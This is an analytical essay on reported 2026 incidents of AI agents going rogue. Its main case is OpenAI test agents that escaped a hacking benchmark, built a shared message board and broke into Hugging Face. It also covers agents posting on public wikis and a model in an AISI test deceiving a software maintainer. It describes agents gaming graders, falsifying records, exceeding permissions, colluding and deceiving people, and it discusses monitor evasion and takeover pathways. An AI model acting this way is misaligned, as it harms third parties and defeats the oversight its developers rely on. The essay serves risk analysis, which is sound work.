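In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. In the same year, other agents used small public websites to exchange messages and answers, and agents in a British government test tried to trick real people into accepting malicious code.

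Together, these incidents show that AI systems with poor judgement can do some of the work of a skilled team of hackers. But the incidents caused little lasting damage, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two accounts of the attack came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning, with help from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work. OpenAI chose the period they could study, which ended on 13 July, and could remove confidential details.

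The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of them are probably impossible. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

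The trouble began two months before the attack. This timeline comes mostly from OpenAI's reports:

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on an internal server and gained internet access | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the server | Staff traced an alarm to the test but let it continue |
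| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and restarted the tests |
| 8–9 July | Started a new message board | No known alarm |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 13–19 July | Gained control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate |

On 8 July, the agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet. That night, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

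Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without using the intended flaw. They expected these answers to fail because the published description of ExploitGym mentions a second check on how an agent got its answer. They spent most of the next few days looking for ways to fool that check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the check worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers on the first night, and the attack did not improve their scores.

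On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of other agents left their projects to join in. By the afternoon, another agent was running its own commands on the servers. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained some private data and the keys to many internal systems.

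Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as the main organisers of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. It used a Chinese AI model in its defence, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July.

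### What did numbers and shared notes add?

A shared message board lets a group of agents combine discoveries that no single member is likely to make. Suppose a break-in requires four discoveries, and an agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone makes all four about once in 100 million attempts. If 700 agents try without communicating, the chance that any of them succeeds is about one in 140,000. But if they post every discovery for the others to use, the group makes all four more than 99% of the time.

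Hacking suits this way of working, because a password either opens an account or doesn't. But about 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and probably shared many blind spots, so the real advantage would have been smaller.

The attack on Hugging Face partly followed this pattern. One agent supplied the login details, others confirmed and spread each new method, and hundreds then used it. But a few agents made most of the important discoveries, and OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to a single instance of the internal model. With enough time, one agent might have done much of this alone. Nobody has published a comparison with a smaller group, so it is hard to tell how much the other agents added.

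Having many agents made a clearer difference to their attempts to fool the grader. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not see how the grading worked. Several agents therefore arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they had stopped, at the risk of failing their own tasks. Others looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to try risky experiments. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent working alone could not have done some of these experiments.

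One agent became an organiser. It took over the notes of another agent, which had started the board and had the same task but a much smaller budget. The organiser then gave out about a tenth of all the assignments posted while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this organiser, directly or through another agent.

The agents' teamwork was uneven, as it was in Anthropic's experiments with teams of agents. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. After that, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.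 By 13 July, the agents had still not found a general way to fool the grader.

Copying also spread bad behaviour. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the group. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This was a correlated failure, since nearly all the agents ran on the same model and responded to the same pressure in the same way.

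A minority of agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. Resistance was better organised in a Google DeepMind experiment, in which researchers gave 100 agents a set of unsolved mathematical problems and an official message board, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*. Within an hour, some agents had found a way to cheat and shared it with the rest. Others then used the same channels to expose false proofs, file complaints and organise boycotts. The researchers recommend giving agents a channel that people can monitor, because agents without one may build their own in secret.

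### Were the agents too fast to stop?

The agents worked quickly, carrying out tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Once the agents could run commands on Hugging Face's servers, the company had only hours to respond.

OpenAI had far longer, since its alarm of 19 July came nearly ten weeks after an agent left the first note. In late June, staff investigating an earlier alarm identified the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders who handled the server failure in July did not realise that the board existed or that it mattered. People saw several warning signs but did not understand them or did not pass them on, so the delays had little to do with speed.

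OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Since the incident, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which would have been fast enough in this case.

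Persistence mattered more than speed. OpenAI had trained the internal model to keep working on hard problems, and gave some agents enough compute to run for days. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to find the message board and take part. Of the tasks agents discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Many agents correctly concluded that their task was impossible but looked for a way to cheat instead of reporting the problem and stopping.

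### What came from internet access and hacking skill?

The agents used the internet to get login details and access to a computer outside OpenAI, from which they launched much of the attack. They also found the description of ExploitGym there that misled them about the grading. But the incident shows little about direct reach to people, because the agents dealt almost entirely with computers. One agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another told it not to.

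The agents needed to be skilled at hacking. They found several previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and in software that OpenAI used, and worked out how to combine them. Without this skill, even a thousand agents sharing notes for weeks might not have broken into any well-secured system.

The agents may have achieved more as a group than their individual skill would suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the hardest simulated network from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the internal model was comparable to it in scale. Yet agents running on these two models together broke into a real company. The comparison is only suggestive, because the internal model was trained differently and the two networks may not have been equally hard to enter.

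### How good was the agents' judgement?

Wijk and colleagues write that the AI agents that helped with their investigation had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". They were not describing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records.

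This is indirect evidence about the attackers, because only about 5% of them ran on the same model. The attackers' mistakes are better evidence. They spent days trying to defeat a nonexistent check, and they obeyed orders from strangers on an unauthorised message board. They also made little effort to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 7% of the agents whose records they studied had falsified part of those records, but the cases they found were small, obvious trials, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the automated grader.

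The agents' poor judgement did not protect Hugging Face, because the attack required little judgement. After most mistakes, the agents lost only time and could try again. Their poor judgement probably made the attack easier to discover and investigate, though. A group with the same technical skill and better judgement might have used less of the server's capacity, left fewer messages and stopped once it had the answers. It is worrying that such careless agents could do this much, and nobody has yet seen how well people would cope with a careful group.

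### Messages on public websites

Other agents misbehaved without having to break out of anything. On 4 September, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a small, volunteer-run German wiki. The agents described themselves as OpenAI's and had permission to use the web for research tasks. They used the German wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions, and some posed as its moderators. The researchers think these agents were probably separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

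Within days, researchers had identified at least 12 more websites that the agents had used, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text-sharing sites*. Agents had made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. On simple text-sharing sites, they had exchanged more than 100 messages, some about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. They had also requested a single page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times, and collected public crime figures from an FBI site using access keys that other people had left exposed.

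None of this required unusual ability, and the harm was correspondingly small. The agents cluttered other people's websites and evaded limits on automated use, but there is no sign that they obtained secret information. They were able to cause a nuisance in many places at once because there were many of them and they had internet access.

Outsiders found this activity without access to OpenAI's systems. The Nightingale researchers believe OpenAI had already discovered the German message board and kept quiet about it. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment. If companies don't disclose such cases, the known ones may be a small share of the total.

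### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI tested AI agents' hacking skills with internet access on and some of the models' safeguards off. Some agents targeted people and organisations unconnected to the test. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, these agents tried to trick people into adding malicious code to a publicly developed software project. Fortune (2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model also created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in the same round of testing.

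AISI later identified Claude Mythos 5 as the model that submitted the malicious code and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

This case is more relevant than the Hugging Face attack to the worry that AI systems could manipulate people. A few invented contributors can make a demand look widely supported, as networks of false accounts do on social media. The case shows that a model may try to deceive someone to complete a task. But the agents approached very few people, so it doesn't show that a model could deceive thousands without anyone noticing.

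### A warning or a case of negligence?

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, considers it a major warning and doubts that future groups of agents will be so easy to catch. OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot". In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls it the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching levels of ability and independence at which it may become catastrophically dangerous.

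Others blame the people who ran the tests. The computer scientist Vishal Misra and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade point to lax security and training that rewarded this kind of behavior. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give agents powerful hacking tools and leave them running unsupervised for days. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, says in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little reason to impose safety controls on their own.

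OpenAI's findings support much of this criticism. During training, agents had earned rewards after cheating and after exploring parts of the system they had no reason to use, which made them more likely to do both again. The company had also left out protections that its public products have. In its later tests, agents running with the software and instructions that come with ChatGPT were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task.

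Reducing rule-breaking a hundredfold may still not be enough when a company runs very many agents. If 1,000 agents in a large test would otherwise break the rules, about ten still will, and one of them can post its discoveries for the others. Better security would have made the attack much less likely, but according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think it will not be enough as agents become more capable.

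Some experts object to the word "rogue", and they are right that nothing suggests the agents hated anyone or had planned to escape. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the AI had done what it was asked and had cheated to do it. An expert quoted in Live Science compared it to a dog that is told to fetch a ball and finds the garden gate open. But a dog does not know that the park is out of bounds, whereas the agents had instructions from ExploitGym to use only the intended flaw, and many of them wrote, before attacking Hugging Face, that doing so was outside their task. They could also already produce the right answers days before the attack.

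The mathematician Maurice Chiodo thinks groups of semi-intelligent systems that collude are more dangerous than a single superintelligence. The attack gives this view some support, because agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart formed a large group on their own. Redwood Research argues that this kind of coordination could do lasting damage even if most agents think only about their current task. For example, agents could weaken a company's security or leave messages that influence later, more capable models. A mild version of this happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the server.

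### What have rogue agents not done?

"Rogue" covers several kinds of conduct, and some are much more dangerous than others. By late 2026, the public record looked like this:

| Conduct without anyone's orders | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| Cheating on a task | Yes, often |
| Secretly working with other agents | Yes, in groups of up to about 1,200 |
| Breaking into another organisation | Yes, at Hugging Face and a few smaller targets |
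| Deceiving outsiders to get their help | Yes, on a small scale in AISI's test |
| Falsifying or deleting records | Yes, though the known cases were limited |
| Copying its own weights to outside computers | No known case beyond laboratory tests |
| Surviving after its developer tries to shut it down | No known case |
| Pursuing a long-term aim unrelated to its task | No clear case |

The last three would make an incident much harder to end. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used outside computers as tools, but their models kept running on OpenAI's machines and at OpenAI's expense. When OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the tests and lock away the internal model's weights. It would not have had that option if the agents had been running on their own copies elsewhere.

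The agents' aims were also narrow. Some began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group, even when it did not help with their own task. But the group's purpose was still to pass a test. A group that aimed to keep running would have had a strong reason to hide from people and copy itself, and these agents showed little sign of trying to do either.

### Which of the three claims do the incidents support?

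The Hugging Face attack best supports a mixture of claim (b), that many copies can be dangerous together, and claim (c), that a system can be dangerous because it is superhuman in one field. Neither fits perfectly. Claim (b) concerns systems at roughly human level in general, but these agents had serious gaps in judgement. Claim (c) requires superhuman skill, and the attack did not show that the agents were better than the best human hackers. It did show that a large group of agents that are very good at hacking can break into a well-defended company without much general competence. The public websites suggest that similar numbers of agents mostly produce clutter when they use little hacking skill.

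AISI's test is the best evidence for claim (a), that a single system below general human level is dangerous. Mythos 5 chose a real target and tried to deceive a real person. But the attempt did no harm, so it is stronger evidence that the system would try to cause damage than that it could cause much.

None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, partly because the agents were trying to get information from Hugging Face and had no reason to destroy anything. A criminal or a government with agents as capable as OpenAI's could order them to wipe computers, as the NotPetya worm did, without waiting for them to go rogue.

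## Does serious danger still depend on general ability?

How much general ability an AI system needs to be seriously dangerous depends on how long the damage has to last. A few abilities may be enough to cause a temporary disaster, especially if a human attacker supplies the plan. The system would probably need most human abilities to cause irreversible harm, because people would keep trying to stop it.

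### Why is a lasting catastrophe harder to cause?

An attacker with many copies can fail hundreds of times and still succeed once. After the attack, the people trying to recover have this advantage, because they can keep trying. Suppose an AI system has seized a country's power grid, and people make 50 independent attempts to take it back, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that the system keeps control through all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. To have an even chance of keeping control, it would have to reduce each attempt's chance of success to about 1.4%.

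Recovery from a cyberattack can be quick. The shipping company Maersk, one of the worst-hit victims of the NotPetya worm, reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers within ten days.

To have lasting effects, a system would therefore have to plan over months or years and change its plan when people responded unexpectedly. It would also need sound judgement about opponents who were studying it and setting traps, the ability to recover from its own mistakes, and a secure supply of electricity, chips and repairs. Speed and extra copies would make these requirements easier to meet, but the system would still have to meet them all.

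Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay sceptical of most predictions of AI catastrophe, recommends looking closely at the actual pathways to one. The pathways differ a great deal in what they require:

| Outcome | What it seems to require | What a human attacker could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption for days or weeks, such as blackouts or frozen payments | Skill at breaking into computers | The aim, the targets and the timing |
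| A disaster that kills many people | Expert knowledge and usually physical work | The aim, the equipment and much of the judgement |
| Permanent loss of human control | Planning over years, deception, recovery from setbacks and a hold on power and chips | Help at the start, but probably not for years |
| Human extinction | A weapon that reaches nearly everyone, or permanent control followed by the destruction of humanity | The aim and some of the physical work |

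Extinction does not strictly require general ability, because a system could in principle help destroy humanity without being able to run the world afterwards. But killing nearly everyone is much harder than killing many people. Some people live in remote places, and the rest would take precautions once they understood the danger. General ability is more likely to be necessary for permanent control, which a system would have to defend for as long as people survived.

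### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of whether AI can carry out long projects comes from METR. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, while METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. In simplified form:

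chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's first results, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, so k was about 1.

A 16-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 16 hours. The model may finish them much faster, and the figure doesn't measure how long it can work before it fails. If k is 1, the same model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of less than ten minutes. Its chance of completing a month's work (160 hours) is about 9%. That may be enough for someone who can keep trying and recognise a success, but not for a system with only one chance to seize control of something.

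In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range from 6 to 98 hours. The range was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Leading models have improved considerably since then.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks themselves. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of METR's test tasks, have public solutions, so models may have seen the answers in training. It is unclear how many of these are among the 97. Memorised answers would inflate the horizon, but they cannot explain everything AI now does. For example, nobody had published a translation of the 500,000-line program before AI converted it into another programming language.

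The kind of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have a clear goal that software can check, and METR found that models do worse on messier ones. None of the tasks has an opponent who changes the situation partway through. The measure is good evidence that AI can carry out long technical work, but weak evidence about whether it could carry out a plan that people resist for years.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In a first round of tests, they had leading agents carry out AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

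### How good is AI's judgement when people resist?

Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5.2 sped up research but showed poor judgement. The 32 participants used the model for up to 16 hours on one of two research scenarios, one of which concerned viruses that infect bacteria. Twenty-seven thought they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, roughly seven times as long. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was.

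Someone with good judgement can correct such failures, so they protect less against an expert who misuses the model than against an amateur or the model acting alone. Such failures would also hurt the system more when it has opponents, because a bad plan can show them what it is trying to do.

METR has tested part of such a contest. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Unlike a person, who can plan silently, current models do much of their planning in text that monitors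 can read.

An AI agent can start misbehaving more easily than it can continue. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and found that they could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, in which they run without the company's knowledge or permission. They would then need judgement to keep it running while staff searched for it.

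The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a new message board within about two days of losing their notes, which is some evidence that agents can recover from disruption. But OpenAI had erased the notes by accident while fixing a fault, and nobody has seen a group of agents recover from a determined effort to shut it down.

### Could AI get by on human infrastructure?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity, argue that an AI system does not need its own factories to begin with. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from an online supplement to their 2025 book, they say that AI can use the computers, industrial machines and DNA laboratories that people have already built, and could then use those to build its own supply chain.

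The first half of this argument also applies to limited systems, since an agent can break into a factory's computers without knowing how to build a factory, but the second half describes a superintelligence. Chips wear out, power stations need fuel and repairs, and the robots of 2026 fail at most household tasks, so a system that got rid of the people who do this work would soon lose its electricity.

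An AI's dependence on human workers protects people only if the AI recognises that it needs them. A system with good judgement would keep those workers alive until it could replace them, but a careless one might damage something it needs. A human attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible may not care whether the AI survives.

In Karnofsky's scenario, hundreds of millions of human-level copies defeat humanity, and one of their steps is to gather their hardware at sites that people cannot interfere with. The scenario leaves out most of the politics of training such a model. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 operations. At 2021 prices of about 10^17 operations per dollar, that would have cost $10 trillion, or roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. Chips have become cheaper, but governments would still notice a project on that scale, and the leading ones would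 probably fund or control it. Rivals might try to steal the model, cut off the project's supply of chips or attack its data centres before the model was ready.

It is also not obvious what so many new workers would do at first. Research produces designs, but people still have to build prototypes, run trials, get approval and find materials. A company that hired a hundred million people in a year could not put most of them to good use.

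These objections make the scenario slower and less predictable, but they do not refute it. Fear of attack might lead governments to build data centres with their own power supplies and military protection, the kind of site the AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would need. Military use would also give AI systems control of weapons and machinery that they would otherwise have to seize. And a takeover might require far fewer than hundreds of millions of copies.

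### Why does METR think the risk is low?

Limited ability seems to be the main reason current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models is unlikely to lead to catastrophic harm. It first argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It then argues that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from less severe kinds. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

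METR published a review of this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

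Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of high risk is 20% before a review, and that the review finds low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low and 50% of the time when it is high. A finding of low risk then reduces the chance of high risk only to about 12%. The October review was also fairly light, since it relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but removed nothing.

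METR had reached similar verdicts before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on the models' limited capabilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no", but other evidence showed that the model could not do such research. In a separate review of the same model, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence is not available before a model's release, or for a model that a company uses only internally.

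AI is already fast and widely copied, so its danger is now limited more by its ability. This limit is less dependable than strong safeguards, which last as long as a company maintains them, because it disappears as developers improve their models, without anyone deciding to give it up. When a model gains a new ability, every instance has it at once. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still judged in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

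The missing ability could also be narrow. A model that learned to plan without leaving readable notes would remove much of the protection METR found in its test at Anthropic, even if it remained clumsy at everything else. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models get larger.

### Do slow institutions protect people?

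Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics ignore such bottlenecks because both groups expect superintelligence to remove them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that organisations adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes could be dangerous.

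If that is right, few organisations will soon let a system with poor judgement control power stations or weapons. This is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which people give AI control of everything important within a year or two.

Slow adoption gives much weaker protection against attackers, who do not wait for approval. Criminals were using ARTEX, the hacking tool behind many of the attacks of autumn 2026, within about a month of its publication. Slow institutions can even help attackers, because a hospital that takes years to adopt a new system may also take years to replace an insecure one. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Rather than rely on slow adoption for safety, they argue that society's resilience, the most neglected defence, must become central.

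### Can defensive AI cancel the advantage?

Defenders can use speed and copying too. Their agents can look for flaws before criminals do, and a software company can send one fix to millions of machines. Whether the two sides' advantages cancel out depends on what each side can reach, what it may do without asking permission, and how long its work takes.

Defenders usually have better access than attackers. They have their own source code and network records, and a developer can give them a new model first. *Claude Mythos* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic initially gave its Mythos model only to companies that could use it to repair important software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. In a reply to a critic, quoted in *Anthropic Versus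 Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that many companies had used those months to secure their systems.

A head start helps defenders only as far as they find the flaws that attackers will find later. Anthropic's search for software flaws suggests that defenders can miss some of them, even when both sides use the same model. If the team of agents had been defenders who repaired everything they found, the much smaller separate search would still have found nine ways to attack.

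Attackers gain more from speed because defenders have to wait for permission and for repairs. Suppose a company publishes a repair, and criminals need 40 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. A hospital needs 30 days to install the repair: 10 for technical work and 20 for testing, approval and finding a time to restart its machines. It finishes 10 days before the criminals can attack. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster for both sides, the criminals need 4 days and the hospital needs 21, so the hospital is exposed for 17 days.

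The hospital could cut the 20 days by testing less, but then a faulty repair might shut it down. Better preparation would help more. For instance, spare machines would let staff install repairs without interrupting care.

Defenders also need AI they can trust. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, argues that the Hugging Face investigation was a real test of using AI against rogue AI, and that the approach fell short. The records METR obtained were about as long as 10,000 novels, and the AI agents that read most of them sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view. One did not identify an attacker's use of stolen login details as clearly malicious. Another suggested that even this account might be too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the attackers' own unauthorised message board.

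Albergotti claims more about defence in general than the case supports. The analysts misjudged motives and permission, but much defensive work is simpler to check, for example by testing whether a repaired program still contains the flaw. Hugging Face used AI in its own defence, and OpenAI thinks its monitoring software would have raised the alarm before the break-in if it had been running. People also caught the analysts' errors, though that is easier after an attack than during one.

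But Albergotti is right that the hardest part of the job is judging whether an agent is allowed to do what it is doing. Poor judgement therefore limits both attackers and defenders, and it may hurt defenders more, since an attacker who misjudges one target can try another. Albergotti thinks the necessary tools may be so expensive that governments will have to help pay for them.

### Is the period before human level too short to matter?

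Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the hard part with computers is solving a problem at all, and that high volume and speed follow soon after. Speech recognition, for example, required the most powerful computers for only a few years. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025, soon after its release. They therefore expect that once the first AI exists that could take over with a million copies, a million copies of it will soon be running.

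Once an AI system has an ability, many copies with that ability will probably be running soon after, since developers already run large fleets of their newest models. But this does not show that general human-level ability will soon follow the first dangerous ability. If copies do follow quickly, limited systems become more dangerous, because a model that learns to break into networks can soon do so in thousands of places at once.

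How long AI stays below human level depends on the pace of progress. Opus 4.6's time horizon of 14.5 hours, by METR's measure, would have to double about seven times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That would take about four years at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, a little over two years at the four-month rate of 2024 and 2025, and about 14 months at one doubling every two months. The faster rates are plausible. Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023, according to METR findings reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Even a one-year horizon would not amount to general human-level ability, because METR's tasks are mostly technical and involve no opponent.

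Some forecasters now expect a very short period. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* (2026) that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". In the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario, AI rapidly improves itself in 2027. Mowshowitz also takes these risks seriously, but thinks many people have revised their forecasts too far and advises readers to prepare for the possibility that life in 2029 will look mostly normal.

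A short period of limited AI leaves less time for accidents and misuse. If limited systems had a 5% chance of causing a major disaster each year, the risk over four years would be about 19%. But a short period also gives hospitals and power companies less time to replace insecure equipment, and it ends with systems that may have the judgement today's models lack. If Mowshowitz's slower case comes true, criminals will have several years to learn how to combine their own judgement with models that are already very good at hacking.

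## Which danger thresholds do developers and governments use?

Most danger thresholds are based on what one copy of an AI model can do, or how much computing power its developer used to train it. Few account for how fast the model works, how many copies are running or how many people use it.

A capability threshold specifies an ability, a way of testing for it, and a duty that follows if a model has it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards during development, not only at release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level.

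Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold is often the weakest part of the process. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. But it admitted that this ability was getting harder to rule out, and that its conclusion relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

A short test can also miss dangers that come from running a model many times. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network on 2% of attempts. A tester who runs it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success, while someone who runs it 150 times has a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Testers can allow for this by making more attempts, or by letting a team of agents share what they find, but only if they consider the number of attempts and agents part of the danger.

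### Why did developers drop self-replication?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all once had a threshold for autonomous replication, and all three later removed or demoted it.

Most of Anthropic's change happened in October 2024, though some accounts date it to 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the first version, from 2023, treated replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint", which led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out the threats, and that it no longer thought replication at the level first considered required the stricter safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July has four thresholds, none of them about replication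 or persuasion. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one automated research.

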